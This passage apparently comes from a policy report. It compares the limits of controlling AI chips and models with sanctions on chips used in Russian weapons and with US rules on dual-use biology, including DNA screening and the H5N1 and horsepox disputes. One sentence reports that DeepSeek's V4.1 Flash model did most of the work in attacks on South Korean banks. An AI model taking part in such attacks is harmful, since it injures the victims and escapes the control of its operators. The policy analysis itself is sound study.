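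The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of the range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. Cottier and Bye know of two other Chinese sites that might match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028 and estimates that it now draws 170 megawatts. Epoch AI's September ranking of data centres gave Colossus 2 an estimated 946 megawatts, so Colossus 2 gets about 14 times the computing from less than six times the power. China has plenty of electricity and can tolerate some of this waste.

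The wider problem for Huawei is that it makes fewer chips than Nvidia as well as weaker ones. It shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, by SemiAnalysis' count. For 2026, Epoch AI expects this:

| 2026 output | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei would need to make about 39 million chips of its present mix to match Nvidia. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the United States also restricts. Weak chips need fast memory too, so a shortage limits how many chips Huawei can make, even if it settles for lower quality. Using only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei might make around a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Its share would be 3.2% if measured by memory bandwidth, which suits inference better, but Huawei would still be far behind.

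DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Inference on Huawei's chips has gone much better. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. V4.1 Flash did most of the work in the South Korean bank attacks, though nobody has shown which chips it ran on there.

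DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Bloomberg's sources (summarised in TechNode, 2026). It wants them for inference and has no plans to train on them. Together they would equal about 81,000 H100s in arithmetic performance, the same as all of Horinger, and about 191,000 in memory bandwidth. The order would take half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and the site may not open even partially until late 2027.

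### How many agents the chips can run

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the AI chips made over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using models that need less computing power. Somebody with a limited stock of chips can run many more agents by using a weaker model. The choice of model therefore matters as much as the choice of chip, and open-weight models let anyone make this trade.

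But new chips have added to the supply of agents faster than old chips have. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index that rates hardware for inference by memory and by communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li used the index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6 times. The difference came largely from newer chips. Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

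The lesson of the H20, that an old chip with good memory can outperform its TPP rating, also applies to the newest systems, which combine fast memory with very fast links. A government that judged its lead by TPP alone would probably underestimate both what its rival can do with older chips and how far ahead its own companies are.

### When quantity is enough

Having more chips makes up for having weaker ones when a job splits into many separate pieces and the model is good enough for each piece. Such jobs include answering customers, reading a population's messages for a censor, and probing thousands of poorly defended networks. Someone with 6.7 times as many H20s as a rival has H100s would at least match that rival on these jobs and might beat it.

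More chips don't help when no available model can do the job, however cheap each attempt is. Ten slow agents also can't finish a task ten times faster than one if each step depends on the one before. This may matter to an attacker who has to get through a network before someone notices. Spreading one model over more chips can speed it up until the connections between the chips become the limit.

In principle, large numbers of weaker chips could be enough for training. Horinger's chips have a combined peak of about 8 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits. At a third of that speed, they would take about six weeks to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws. They would take a little over two days to perform the roughly 5 × 10^24 operations that went into several strong open-weight models. DeepSeek's failure suggests that the obstacles are software and reliability.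 Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but thinks they could train on Chinese ones at a higher cost when they have to. If Huawei fixes its software, a chip with half the performance of an H100 becomes much more useful with no change to the hardware.

Companies have used recent generations of American chips to train frontier models for about four years on average, so H100s, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, are now reaching that age. A used H100 still has about twice the arithmetic performance of a new Ascend 950. A buyer who collected 100,000 of them would have more computing power than Huawei has at Horinger, and could use software that already works for training. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal to verify that owners decommission obsolete chips is aimed at such buyers.

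## What export controls on mature-node chips in weapons have achieved

Since 2022 the United States and its allies have tried to stop Russia from buying ordinary electronics for its weapons, including chips that cost a couple of dollars. This effort is much broader than the controls on AI chips, which aim to stop a rival from buying the best hardware in bulk. It is the largest recent attempt to restrict trailing-edge technology, so its results are useful evidence about whether governments could restrict older AI.

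### Why weapons run on old chips

The electronics in a missile do fairly simple jobs. Some chips read the motion sensors and satellite signals, and a microcontroller (a small computer on a single chip) works out how far the missile has drifted and adjusts the fins. If it corrects the course 400 times a second and each correction takes 50,000 operations, it needs to do 20 million operations a second. A microcontroller of the kind found in a washing machine can do more than 100 million, so a faster chip wouldn't make the missile more accurate. The parts that switch power to the motors also gain little from a newer process, since larger transistors withstand higher voltages.

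Weapons designers mostly want parts that survive heat and vibration and whose faults engineers already know. Experts cited in *The chip challenge* (Lee, 2022), a Reuters report, say that weapons often use older chips for this reason. Replacing a chip in a finished design can mean changing the circuit board, rewriting the software and retesting the weapon, so armies keep ordering the same parts for as long as they build the weapon, which may be decades.

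Russia makes few of these chips itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes Russia's chip industry as outdated and undersized, with factories that use a 65-nanometre process, about 15 years behind the United States.

The American rules on AI chips don't affect this trade. Their main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, and a microcontroller that does 100 million 32-bit operations a second has a TPP of 0.0032. A government that wants to keep such parts out of missiles has to restrict goods found in nearly every household.

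### What inspectors found in the wreckage

The best-known study of the problem is *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), by Byrne, Somerville and colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It drew on inspections of 27 Russian systems, including cruise missiles, radios and electronic warfare equipment, that Ukrainians had captured or that Russia had fired at them. The systems contained at least 450 different foreign-made components, 317 of which appeared to come from American companies, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022). The American firms Analog Devices and Texas Instruments accounted for nearly a quarter of the Western components. Many of the parts were also in household goods such as microwaves and had never been subject to export controls, as Reuters'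 *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022) noted.

A brand name on a chip doesn't prove who made it. The Chinese edition of the report, RUSI's *矽生命線* (2022), says the team assumed most of the parts were genuine, partly because the Russian government's assessments stressed its reliance on foreign manufacturers. Christopher Cytera of the think tank CEPA cites a Ukrainian estimate that about 70% of the Western-branded parts in drones are genuine. The rest are counterfeits or surplus chips that contract factories made without telling the brand's owner.

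Ukraine's military intelligence agency now keeps a public database of such parts. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it held 6,377 component records from 214 weapon entries by 13 November 2026. The total grows whenever inspectors take another weapon apart, so it is a poor measure of whether Russia is getting more parts or fewer.

The dates on the parts are better evidence. Yurchenko's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026) describes a Geran-4, a jet-powered attack drone, that came down near Kyiv on 12 August. It contained nearly 100 foreign components. Inspectors could date 12 of them, of which seven were made in 2026, three in 2025 and two in 2024. An American company made one of the parts, a diode, which lets current flow in only one direction, in the seventh week of 2026,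 six months before the drone came down. Most of the parts carried no readable date, but Russia was clearly not relying only on chips it had stored before the war.

More demanding weapons depend on the same sources. Livingstone (2026), in *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles*, reports that Ukrainian officials displayed guidance and navigation parts from seven countries, with the United States the leading source. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia’s new mini cruise missile is packed with American technology*, reports that 52 of the 93 foreign parts in a new small cruise missile were American.

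### AI modules in drones

Some recent Russian weapons also carry small AI computers. In August 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence agency announced that it had found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in the new S-71 Monochrome cruise missile. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) says only that the module may mean the missile uses AI. There is stronger evidence that the V2U, a drone that Russia was flying in Ukraine's Sumy region, uses AI. CUAS Hub's *Ukraine reveals AI-guided Russian drone built with foreign components* reports that the V2U can find and select its own targets, using a Jetson Orin mounted in a Chinese minicomputer. Inspectors also found a Jetson developer kit, which Nvidia sells to hobbyists and engineers, in a variant of the Shahed attack drone.

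A drone that recognises its target needs no radio link to an operator, so jamming the link won't stop it, and the recognition can run on a small model. When Nvidia launched the type of module that Ukraine says was found in a Russian cruise missile, it advertised about 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives a total processing performance (TPP) of around 800, half the lowest level in the 2023 rule on AI chips. Shilov (2026) points out in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* that the controls on AI accelerators leave out hardware that runs AI models locally.

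Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, a year before it released the Jetson module that Ukraine says was found in a Russian S-71M missile. Nvidia said that many resellers offer used Jetsons, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*. AI modules are still rare in the wreckage of Russian weapons. Jackson found only nine Nvidia records in the Ukrainian database, though one record can represent a part that Russia uses in hundreds of drones.

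### How the allies responded

The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan agreed on a common high-priority list of 50 kinds of goods that Russia needs for its weapons. Customs officers and banks can check for these goods instead of examining all trade with Russia. The list has six tiers, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a study by Ukraine's KSE Institute.

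| Tier | Goods |
|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits, such as processors and memory chips |
| 2 | Wireless and satellite navigation electronics, and simple electronic parts |
| 3.A | Single-function components such as transistors, navigation equipment, digital cameras |
| 3.B | Bearings, optical parts and other mechanical components |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics |
| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools |

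The allies also blacklisted companies involved in the trade. Livingstone counts nearly 24,000 sanctions since 2022 on people and organisations linked to Russia. But trading companies are cheap to set up. In *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia* (2024), Kossek and Stewart describe short-lived firms in Hong Kong and China selling to short-lived firms in Russia. New firms appear soon after the allies sanction the old ones.

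Pressure on banks in transit countries has worked faster than most other measures in this record. In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's arms industry. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), an earlier edition of the KSE study, shows that Indian exports of tier 3.A goods to Russia rose from at most $10 million in an average month of 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. In July 2024 an American Treasury official had reportedly written to India's banking association with a veiled threat, and by September the trade had fallen to $7 million. Some of it may have moved to other routes.

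### How much Russia still buys

Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that the value of Russia's imports of high-priority goods has fallen by more than half, even though its arms factories need more of them than before the war. Direct sales from the allies have almost stopped. China's share of these imports has risen from between 25% and 30% to about 75%.

These figures come from other countries' reported sales to Russia, because Russia no longer publishes detailed trade data. Sellers who fear sanctions have reason to hide their sales, and KSE's researchers acknowledge that they undercount evasion. Kossek and Stewart compared exporting countries' records with Russian customs records for tier 1 chips up to 2023, when many of the Russian records were still available, and got opposite results.

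| Monthly imports of tier 1 chips | Sellers' reports | Russian customs records |
|---|---|---|
| Before the invasion | $80–100 million | $50–150 million |
| After the invasion, to the end of 2023 | One half to one third of the earlier level | About $200 million in mid-2023, nearly $300 million at the peaks |

The customs records are probably closer to the truth for those years, since a Russian importer had less reason than a Hong Kong exporter to hide the goods. But the total weight of the imports in those records fell slightly while their value rose, so Russia was paying more for about the same amount. The Carnegie Endowment likewise concluded in March 2024 that Russia's supplies of transistors and microprocessors had returned to prewar levels. Most of the pressure on banks came after that, so the fall that KSE reports for later years may be real, but nobody outside Russia can check it against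 full customs records.

### What Russia pays

*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a Bank of Finland paper, found that the price of sanctioned goods rose even when they came from countries that had imposed no sanctions. Between 2021 and 2024, Chinese exporters raised their prices for export-controlled goods by an average of 87% for Russian buyers and 9% for others, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). For example, Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13% fewer, so each one cost about twice as much (Fortune, 2025).

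Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that Russia paid China about four times as much as other customers did for high-priority goods in 2025, a mark-up of around 300%. The mark-up falls below 50% when they compare the prices Russia pays all its suppliers with world prices, because suppliers outside China charge Russia little extra in the two tiers with the highest value. The 300% mark-up may also partly reflect Russia buying better versions of the same goods, since it was already paying China more than other customers did in 2021.

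The effect of a mark-up depends on how much of a weapon's cost it applies to. If a drone costs $50,000 to build and contains $2,000 of foreign electronics, a 40% mark-up on the electronics adds $800 to the drone's cost, or less than 2%. Quadrupling their price adds $6,000, or 12%, and a government at war can afford either increase.

### Substitutes and delays

Russia can replace suppliers more easily for some goods than for others. In 2025 China supplied 95% of Russia's reported imports of static converters, which change electric current from one form to another. Before the war, allied countries had supplied about half. In *Working Around Sanctions* (2025), Emlinger and Lefebvre, of the French research centre CEPII, found that countries outside the sanctions had fully made up the lost supply for two-thirds of strategic products. A drone maker can also redesign around Chinese parts. A reporter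 for Nordsint's *Geraniums in Bloom* (2026) posed as a Russian military contractor and ordered anti-jamming antennas from the Chinese company Harxon, which evaded China's export rules by labelling its shipments as farm equipment. Harxon and a linked shell company make most of the satellite navigation antennas found in Geran wreckage.

Advanced integrated circuits are harder for Russia to replace. Chinese-brand chips made up less than 10% of its tier 1 imports in Kossek and Stewart's data, and the KSE researchers suspect that much of what Hong Kong sells is Western chips resold at a mark-up.

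Leaked emails from Ruselectronics, a Russian state-owned group that makes military electronics, show how it sought American chips in the first months of the full-scale war in 2022. Kyiv Independent's *We tried to buy American chips as a Russian defense manufacturer* describes a supplier that had promised Analog Devices chips for May. In March, the supplier wrote that the American company had stopped deliveries, but that unnamed foreign partners could get the chips by September or October. Other suppliers offered the same brands at higher prices, and workarounds made chips about 40% more expensive for Russian importers. One Ruselectronics subsidiary insisted on a particular American chip because the alternatives did not meet its design documents.

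The emails also suggest that the group had no significant stock of chips when the war began. Russian imports of tier 1 chips from the Netherlands had tripled in December 2021, so someone was stockpiling, but perhaps not the factories that needed the parts.

In February 2025, the Kyiv Independent's reporters posed as employees of a Russian arms maker and asked two dozen Russian suppliers for American chips. Ten said they could deliver, and several quoted times of six weeks to three months. One sent a list of its warehouse stock, which included millions of Western-branded chips. The test shows that after three years of controls, a Russian arms maker could still find willing sellers by email. The reporters did not take delivery, so it does not show how reliable the suppliers were.

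### The two-dollar chip

Manufacturers often can't tell where their cheap chips end up. Lee describes a chip costing less than $2 that the American company Marvell shipped to a distributor in Asia in 2009. The distributor sold it to a broker that later went out of business, and in 2016 Lithuania recovered a Russian surveillance drone with the chip inside. Marvell's investigators couldn't trace the chip past the broker.

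Marvell had broken no rule. A sanction imposed in 2014, when the West first restricted arms sales to Russia, would have come five years too late for this chip. Chipmakers sell their most advanced processors directly to large customers, but commodity chips pass through several resellers. Lee cites a forecast that the industry would ship 578 billion chips in 2022, about 64% of them commodity. Russia accounted for less than 0.1% of world chip purchases before the war, so its orders are easy to hide.

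Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, told Lee that makers could build a cryptographic key into each high-end processor so that it works only after someone authenticates it. The key would add little to the cost of a processor that sells for thousands of dollars, but it could cost more than a $2 chip.

### Higher costs but no cutoff

The controls have raised Russia's costs, delayed some deliveries and made it dependent on Chinese sellers who charge it more, but they have not cut off the supply of chips to its arms factories. Jack Watling and Gary Somerville wrote in June 2024 that the effort to curb Russian arms production had so far "failed to have a material impact". Output has grown since. Ukrainian intelligence officials said that Russia planned to build about 11,000 strike drones in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand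 strike drones this month*, and Ukrainian military officials put Russia's output of ballistic and high-speed missiles at more than 100 a month.

Russia might have built more weapons without the controls, so rising output doesn't prove that they did nothing. Simola (2026), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, judges that the sanctions have constrained the technology available for the war. But nobody has shown how many weapons the controls prevented, and the new factories and the chips made in 2026 are evidence against the claim that they crippled Russian production.

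### What each position can take from this

The number of goods and companies involved is an argument for concentrating on the frontier. The allies have had to watch 50 kinds of products and thousands of small traders, and the trade continues. Advanced AI chips have few makers, who know most of their buyers, so the same officials would probably achieve more by focusing on those chips.

Supporters of restrictions on older models and chips can answer that a partial restriction is still worth having. The controls presumably make chips harder and more expensive for Russia to get than if it could buy them directly from Texas Instruments. The sudden fall in Indian exports also suggests that some of the failure came from weak enforcement, which governments could improve. Ukraine is still asking its allies to align their blacklists and tighten export licensing. A small criminal group facing the same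 obstacles might give up, because it wouldn't have a state budget and an intelligence service to help it buy chips, as Russia does.

People who would rather prepare society can point to Ukraine, which has had to assume the drones will come and build defences against them. But the war also shows that knowing about a threat for years doesn't guarantee enough defences against it. Livingstone reports that Ukraine's partners have cut its supply of Patriot interceptors to about 50 or 60 a month, which is far too few to match Russia's monthly missile output even if every interceptor hits.

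### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A Geran-4 drone destroys its electronics when it explodes, so Russia has to buy a new set for each one it builds. Every mark-up and delay therefore applies again to each new batch. If all 11,000 drones planned for August had needed 100 foreign parts each, Russia would have had to find 1.1 million parts for that month alone. The real number is probably lower because many of the drones are simpler models.

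Controls that only partly succeed are valuable against goods such as chips but nearly worthless against an AI model that anyone can copy, unless they buy time for something else. If customs officers stopped 90% of the chips on their way to Russia, its factories would have a tenth of the chips they wanted and could build perhaps a tenth of the drones. If a government blocked 90% of the attempts to download an open-weight model, the people who succeeded could make unlimited copies for everyone else at almost no cost, so within days the block might have made hardly any difference.

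The comparison is more useful for AI hardware, because AI chips are also physical and officials can count them. They aren't used up the way a missile's chips are, so one smuggled H100 may keep working for years. But a large cluster is much harder to hide than a box of microcontrollers, so the trade in $2 chips probably makes controls on large clusters look less promising than they are.

Russia has to buy or smuggle a Jetson module for each drone, so controls can raise the cost of every drone. But once its engineers have a program that recognises a tank, they can copy it onto every module they get.

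### Western reliance on Chinese chips

American officials also worry about the opposite problem, that China could come to control the supply of mature-node chips that Western industry depends on. In December 2024 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation into China's support for its chipmakers, looking at industries such as defence, cars, medical devices and the electrical grid. A year later it concluded that China was targeting the chip industry for dominance in a way that burdened American commerce, a finding that gave it the legal power to impose tariffs.

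USTR set the new tariff at zero. The rate will rise on 23 June 2027 to a level that the government has yet to choose, on top of an existing 50% tariff on Chinese semiconductors, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026). USTR must announce the rate at least 30 days beforehand. Sheppard Mullin's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip* points out that leaving the rate open lets President Trump adjust it as his trade truce with China nears its end. The tariff applies only to chips imported on their own, so it does not cover a Chinese chip inside an imported washing machine.

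Dependence on Chinese mature-node chips is more serious than the dependence on Chinese AI models that the House committee chairmen feared. If Beijing stopped exporting these chips, a carmaker that relied on them would have to halt production once its stock ran out, and qualifying a new supplier could take many months.

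## What the control of dual-use biology shows

Governments have tried for decades to control both old and new dangers in biology, so the field is a useful test of whether rules can cover older technology and the frontier at once. Much of the debate is about dual-use research, which is done for good ends but has results that could also help someone cause serious harm.

Plague is an old danger whose bacterium scientists identified in 1894. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory worker in Ohio, ordered three vials of it by mail using a false letterhead. Prosecutors could convict him only of fraud, because a private citizen could legally own the bacterium. Congress tightened the law in 1996 and again after the anthrax letters of 2001. Under the resulting Federal Select Agent Program, anyone who holds a listed pathogen or toxin must register with the government.

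An old pathogen can become more dangerous with time. Countries stopped vaccinating against smallpox around 1980, after eradicating it, so most people alive today have no protection against the virus.

The main American controls cover different parts of the problem.

| Control | What it restricts | Mainly old or new knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules | Holding, sending or using listed pathogens and toxins | Old |
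| Export controls | Sending listed agents, some equipment and some technical information abroad | Old |
| Screening of DNA orders | Buying the genetic material of dangerous organisms | Old |
| Funding review | Doing risky experiments with federal money | New |
| Publication review | Printing risky methods or results | New |

### Experiments of concern

In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook, New York, built a working poliovirus from DNA ordered from commercial suppliers. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, point out that the result didn't surprise specialists, since researchers had worked out the virus's genetic sequence in 1981. But the experiment showed that someone could make a virus without a sample of it. Eckard Wimmer, who led the work, said he meant it as a warning.

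The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, responded to such work with *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). A committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink named seven kinds of "experiments of concern": those that would defeat a vaccine, make a microbe resist useful drugs, make it more harmful, help it spread, let it infect new species, hide it from detection, or turn it into a weapon.

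The committee proposed reviewing these experiments rather than banning them, because the same results help people who design vaccines. Scientists would review the work at their own universities before it began and at journals before publication. The committee also asked for a national advisory board, and the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004.

### The 1918 influenza virus

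The board's first hard case came a year later, when health officials asked it to review a paper describing how government scientists had rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus. The virus had killed perhaps 50 million people and then disappeared, but researchers recovered its genetic sequence from preserved tissue and from a victim buried in Alaskan permafrost. The board received the paper shortly before it appeared in October 2005. It concluded that the benefits outweighed the risk and asked only for some added text about public health and safety.

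Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, and Bill Joy, a computer scientist, called publishing the genome "extremely foolish" in the *New York Times*. Within weeks the government added the rebuilt virus to the select agent list, which restricted who could hold it but left information about it public.

The danger from the 1918 virus has since shrunk somewhat. In animal experiments, vaccines against the related 2009 pandemic strain protected against the 1918 virus, and many people have now been exposed to the 2009 strain or vaccinated against it. The danger from smallpox has grown, so a regulator can infer very little about a pathogen's risk from its age.

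### The dispute over H5N1

The next dispute, over H5N1 bird flu, went much less smoothly. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use to stand in for people. The US government had funded both teams.

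In December 2011 the advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Those details would go only to people with a good reason to see them. The board feared that someone would copy the experiments, and that an accident or attack with such a virus could be a global disaster.

In March 2012 the board changed its mind and approved Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revised papers made the danger look smaller, in part because Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. The board had also heard new evidence that the findings could help countries recognise dangerous strains in birds. Redaction had also proved impractical. Because of American laws on exports and freedom of information, officials had found no workable way to give the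 details only to approved scientists abroad, and poorer countries that shared virus samples expected to see the results.

Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the outcome they wanted. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his manuscript to an American journal. He got the licence, and both papers appeared in full by June.

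The board made its first decision too late for it to work, whatever one thinks of the second. Fouchier had already described the results at a conference in September 2011, and drafts had circulated among specialists. The day before the board's final vote, the government issued a policy requiring its agencies to look for such work among the projects they funded. The policy covered 15 named agents and seven kinds of effect. Funders paused some of this research in 2014 and resumed it under closer review in 2017.

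### Horsepox

In 2017 it emerged that David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, and his team had built the horsepox virus from mail-order DNA. Horsepox is harmless to people and apparently extinct in nature, but it is a close relative of smallpox. The work took about half a year and $100,000. Tonix, an American company, paid for it in the hope of developing a safer smallpox vaccine.

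Evans used old ideas and did not need a scientific breakthrough. Commercial suppliers could by then make longer pieces of DNA more cheaply, so a project that would have been very hard in 2002 was within a university laboratory's budget. Pilz and colleagues describe the same access effect for AI, caused by cheaper computing rather than cheaper DNA.

Critics such as Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, thought the benefit too small to justify showing others how to synthesize a poxvirus, because governments already had modern smallpox vaccines. Evans answered that a demonstration would settle whether it was possible, and PLOS ONE published the paper in January 2018. American rules barely applied, because the laboratory was Canadian, the money was private, and horsepox was not among the 15 agents they listed.

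### Lists or functions

The controls did not cover horsepox because it was not on a list. Many biologists have wanted to replace lists with definitions based on what an organism or experiment could do instead of what it is called.

It is easy to tell what a list covers. A laboratory either holds a listed agent or doesn't, and a DNA company can program a computer to check. But a list can cover the wrong things. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2004 law that made it a crime, punishable by at least 25 years in prison, to make the smallpox virus without permission. The law covered any virus with more than 85% of smallpox's gene sequence, which arguably included the virus in the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies worried that they might help commit a crime by filling an ordinary order. In 2006 the advisory board asked Congress to repeal the law and suggested exploring a function-based approach,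 but it acknowledged that scientists did not agree on how to identify the sequences that mattered.

A functional definition avoids the difficulty of drawing up a list, but reviewers must then judge what each experiment might do. Competent experts can disagree about whether an experiment might make a microbe spread more easily, and a scientist who can't predict the reviewers' decision may avoid the field.

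### What American policy did from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy that mixed the two methods. It lengthened the list of agents and added a separate category for work that could produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to replace it and suspend federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new and more harmful abilities.

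The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026. It drops the agent list and applies to any biological agent. It bars federal money for research that seeks, or runs a substantial risk of, one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes are almost the same as in the 2012 policy and include greater harm, easier spread, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct agent. Where an outcome is only possible, an independent federal body must first decide that the project falls outside the ban.

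The horsepox work would probably have met the new test, since the policy counts an "information hazard" among the harmful consequences, but the policy wouldn't have applied because it governs institutions that take federal money. It leaves privately funded research to a working group, and according to the policy, stopping all such work would need new legislation. Older rules on materials, including the select agent list and export controls, stay in place. American policy in late 2026 therefore uses lists for old pathogens and a functional test for new experiments.

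The policy's effect depends heavily on how agencies interpret the test. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control of this research, said in an article on the Chinese site Huxiu that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. The article also reports that officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. ASM, the American microbiologists' society, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer laboratories instead of risking a ban on useful work. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies issue their guidance and set up the review. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review panels.

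Under the White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research, publication review remains mostly voluntary. The policy suggests that journals consider stricter review of manuscripts about risky work, and scientists may have to warn a journal in advance as a condition of funding. Research done only on computers is exempt unless it involves a country or institution of concern, even if it produces a design for a new organism. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the organism. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the government chose to monitor developments in AI for biology through an interagency group instead of withholding funds.

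### Screening DNA orders

The genetic sequences of polio, smallpox and the 1918 virus are public and will stay public. But a sequence alone can't infect anyone, and most people who wanted to use one would have to buy DNA. Suppliers' screening software compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences. If there is a match, a person reviews the order and the customer, and the supplier can refuse the sale or tell the police.

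Some companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily after the attacks of 2001. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter showed how patchy the screening was by ordering a short, harmless fragment of the smallpox genome under an invented company name and having it sent to a house in London. That year the advisory board recommended tying federal research money to the use of suppliers that screen. The government adopted a framework to do this in 2024, and Trump ordered it revised in May 2025.

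The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the current rules, which date from 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. Violators can lose their funding for up to five years.

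The duty to buy from certified suppliers phases in and takes full effect in October 2027. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the new policy has replaced the 2024 framework but not yet the 2023 federal guidance, which is voluntary. So as of December 2026, the United States has adopted firm rules, but screening still depends largely on what companies choose to do.

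The policy's largest gap is private buyers. A legal review, *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, put the American share of world purchases at 30% to 40%. If the federally funded customers also place about three-quarters of American orders, the policy directly covers roughly a quarter of the world's orders. Mehta and Hopkins think that rules for the whole American market could reach about half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers. Two bipartisan bills in Congress would cover private sales, but neither is law. The European Union is considering mandatory screening, Britain has voluntary guidance, and China has no national policy, although some of its largest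 suppliers say they screen.

Screening by a quarter or half of DNA suppliers will stop a smaller share of attackers, because a careful attacker will look for a supplier that doesn't screen. This is why the Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* recommends that more than 80% of suppliers screen and that bad actors be kept unsure about which ones do. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June asking Congress to make screening compulsory.

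*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"; 王, 2026) reports further objections from biologists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about buyers who divide an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules cover new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back old machines, so biology has a problem similar to that of second-hand chips. She adds that people can alter pathogens without ordering any synthetic DNA, and supports more spending on vaccines and hospital preparation. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part in time, though he calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

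Lists go out of date in biology too. In 2025 Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues showed in *Science*, in computer tests only, that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a fix that caught most of the redesigned toxins. They also left the most sensitive data out of the paper and gave it to a non-profit that decides who may see it. The board had wanted a similar arrangement for H5N1 in 2011 but could not find one.

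### How far a paper is from a weapon

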